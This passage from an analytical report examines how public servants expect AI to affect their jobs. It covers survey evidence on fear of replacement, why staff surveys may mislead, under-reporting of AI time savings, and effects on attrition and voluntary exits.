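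History gives some support to public servants who expect to keep their jobs. About three-quarters of the US Treasury staff whose work went to the first computers stayed with the department. But employees' experience is a better guide to whether colleagues stay employed than to whether posts survive. The clerical share of full-time office staff halved between 1994 and 2004, though a federal clerk who kept her job throughout the 1990s could easily have concluded that clerical work was safe. The comparison with AI is also limited because none of the earlier machines could read a file and draft the decision.

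### Reasons to doubt them

People tend to think that AI threatens other people's jobs more than their own. In December 2025, 10% of American workers feared for their own job, while 60% expected layoffs or fewer workers in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transport, the figures were 3% and 65%. In the Dutch survey, three-quarters of adults expected certain jobs to disappear. Most people in a King's College London study thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates (Horton, 2026, *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption*).

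Public servants who expect job cuts but also expect to keep their own jobs aren't necessarily engaging in wishful thinking. If an industry is going to lose one job in ten, everybody in it can correctly expect cuts and nine out of ten can correctly expect to stay. In government it's even easier for both expectations to be right, because an office can shrink by a quarter through retirements without anybody losing a job. It would be wishful thinking if the share of staff who worry about their own jobs were well below the share who later lose them, but it's too early to check that. The American state and local employees don't follow the pattern, since more of them worried about their own jobs than expected their department to shrink. That may be particular to public employment, or it may be because one question was about concern and the other about prediction.

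A more serious problem is that the answers are old. The three surveys of public employees that asked about AI date from January, March and autumn 2025, when most staff knew AI as a chat window that helped with emails. Someone who said in early 2025 that her work needed too much judgment for AI may have been right about the AI she had seen, but today's agents can work through a case file for hours. More people now use AI at work, too. NL Times' *11% of Dutch workers have sleepless nights over AI* (2026) cites official figures showing that AI use in Dutch workplaces rose from 40% in mid-2025 to 77% in May 2026. The same article reports a company's survey of 1,575 workers in which 11% worried about AI replacing them.

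Staff surveys also miss the people most likely to lose out. They exclude applicants who never get an interview because of a hiring freeze. The Institute for Government notes that recruitment freezes in the British civil service rarely last for several years, but even a one-year freeze shuts out that year's school leavers. Recent recruits are the next most exposed group. One newly hired service worker interviewed for *AI in the Workplace* expected to be the first to go. After a cut, the next survey also excludes those who left, so average confidence could rise because the most worried people are no longer there to answer.

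### What expectations do to adoption, reporting and leaving

Some staff avoid AI because they fear it will replace them, but distrust of the tools is a more common reason. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) found that among American workers who resisted handing tasks to AI, 45% cited lack of trust in its accuracy or reliability and 23% cited fear of replacement.

Using AI doesn't reliably ease the fear either. In the Turing survey, users were less worried than non-users and far more optimistic about AI in their field (75% against under 40%), but optimists may be more likely to try it. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis analysed four waves of Gallup's panel of American workers between 2023 and early 2026. People who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to expect to lose their job to technology within five years as those who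 used it a few times a month or year.

The Boston study may explain why the results conflict. Bracha and colleagues compared workers by how strongly they agreed that AI had made them more productive. Those who strongly agreed and those who strongly disagreed both had about a 6% chance of being worried about their job, compared with 21% for those in the middle. These middle workers had handed some tasks to AI without feeling much better at the rest, and they were the most likely to report new and unmanageable expectations. If an office follows the same path, fear will peak in the first months after a tool arrives, while managers are still finding out whether it works.

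Fear of job losses can also distort measurements of the time AI saves, because staff who expect the savings to lead to cuts have a strong reason not to report them. In Britain, Laidlaw (2026), president of the Public and Commercial Services Union, writes in *The challenge of AI* that productivity gains could turn into job losses and more intense work. The union has resolved to negotiate an agreement on AI. According to Kaye, its demands in the planned strike ballot include progress towards a four-day week, which would give the saved hours to staff.

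Suppose a tool saves 100 caseworkers four hours each a week, but half of them report only one hour because they fear for their jobs. The tool saves 400 hours, or ten posts, but the reported total is 250 hours, or about six. The opposite error is just as easy to make, because staff who like a tool and might lose it will round up, as users in the British Copilot trials had reason to do. An office should therefore measure savings from case logs wherever it can, and tell staff what it will do with the saved hours before asking them to count any.

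Expecting their job to be eliminated makes workers more likely to resign, but the effect seems small. Because Gallup surveys the same people repeatedly, Makridis could compare each worker's answers over time. When workers thought their job was at least somewhat likely to be eliminated, they were less engaged, more burnt out and 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job. If a fifth of an office of 1,000 felt this way, about eight more people would be job-hunting. As with any attrition, the staff with the most marketable skills will probably leave first.

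Staff who feel threatened by AI may also accept less money to leave. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, and asked workers what guaranteed income, as a share of their pay, would persuade them to give up their job. For each standard deviation more threat they saw from AI, the share fell by two to four percentage points, or £600 to £1,200 a year on a salary of £30,000. AI may not be the cause, since pessimists may ask for less for other reasons, but a finance ministry planning voluntary exits would still pay slightly less where staff are worried about AI.

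The British People Survey can't show how many staff want to leave because of AI or job security. In the median organisation, 19% of staff wanted to leave within a year, and the most common reasons were pay (39%) and promotion within the Civil Service (36%). The list of reasons includes neither AI nor job security, so anyone leaving because of either has to tick "Other" or choose the next best reason.

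Managers can reduce the fear to some extent. In the Gallup data, the link between frequent AI use and fear was 11 points weaker among workers who felt their organisation cared about their wellbeing, and 7 points weaker among those who felt most respected. But public managers often don't control the staffing budget, so they can't honestly promise that posts will stay. They can tell people which tasks the office is about to hand over to AI, and whether it has already promised the savings to the finance ministry.
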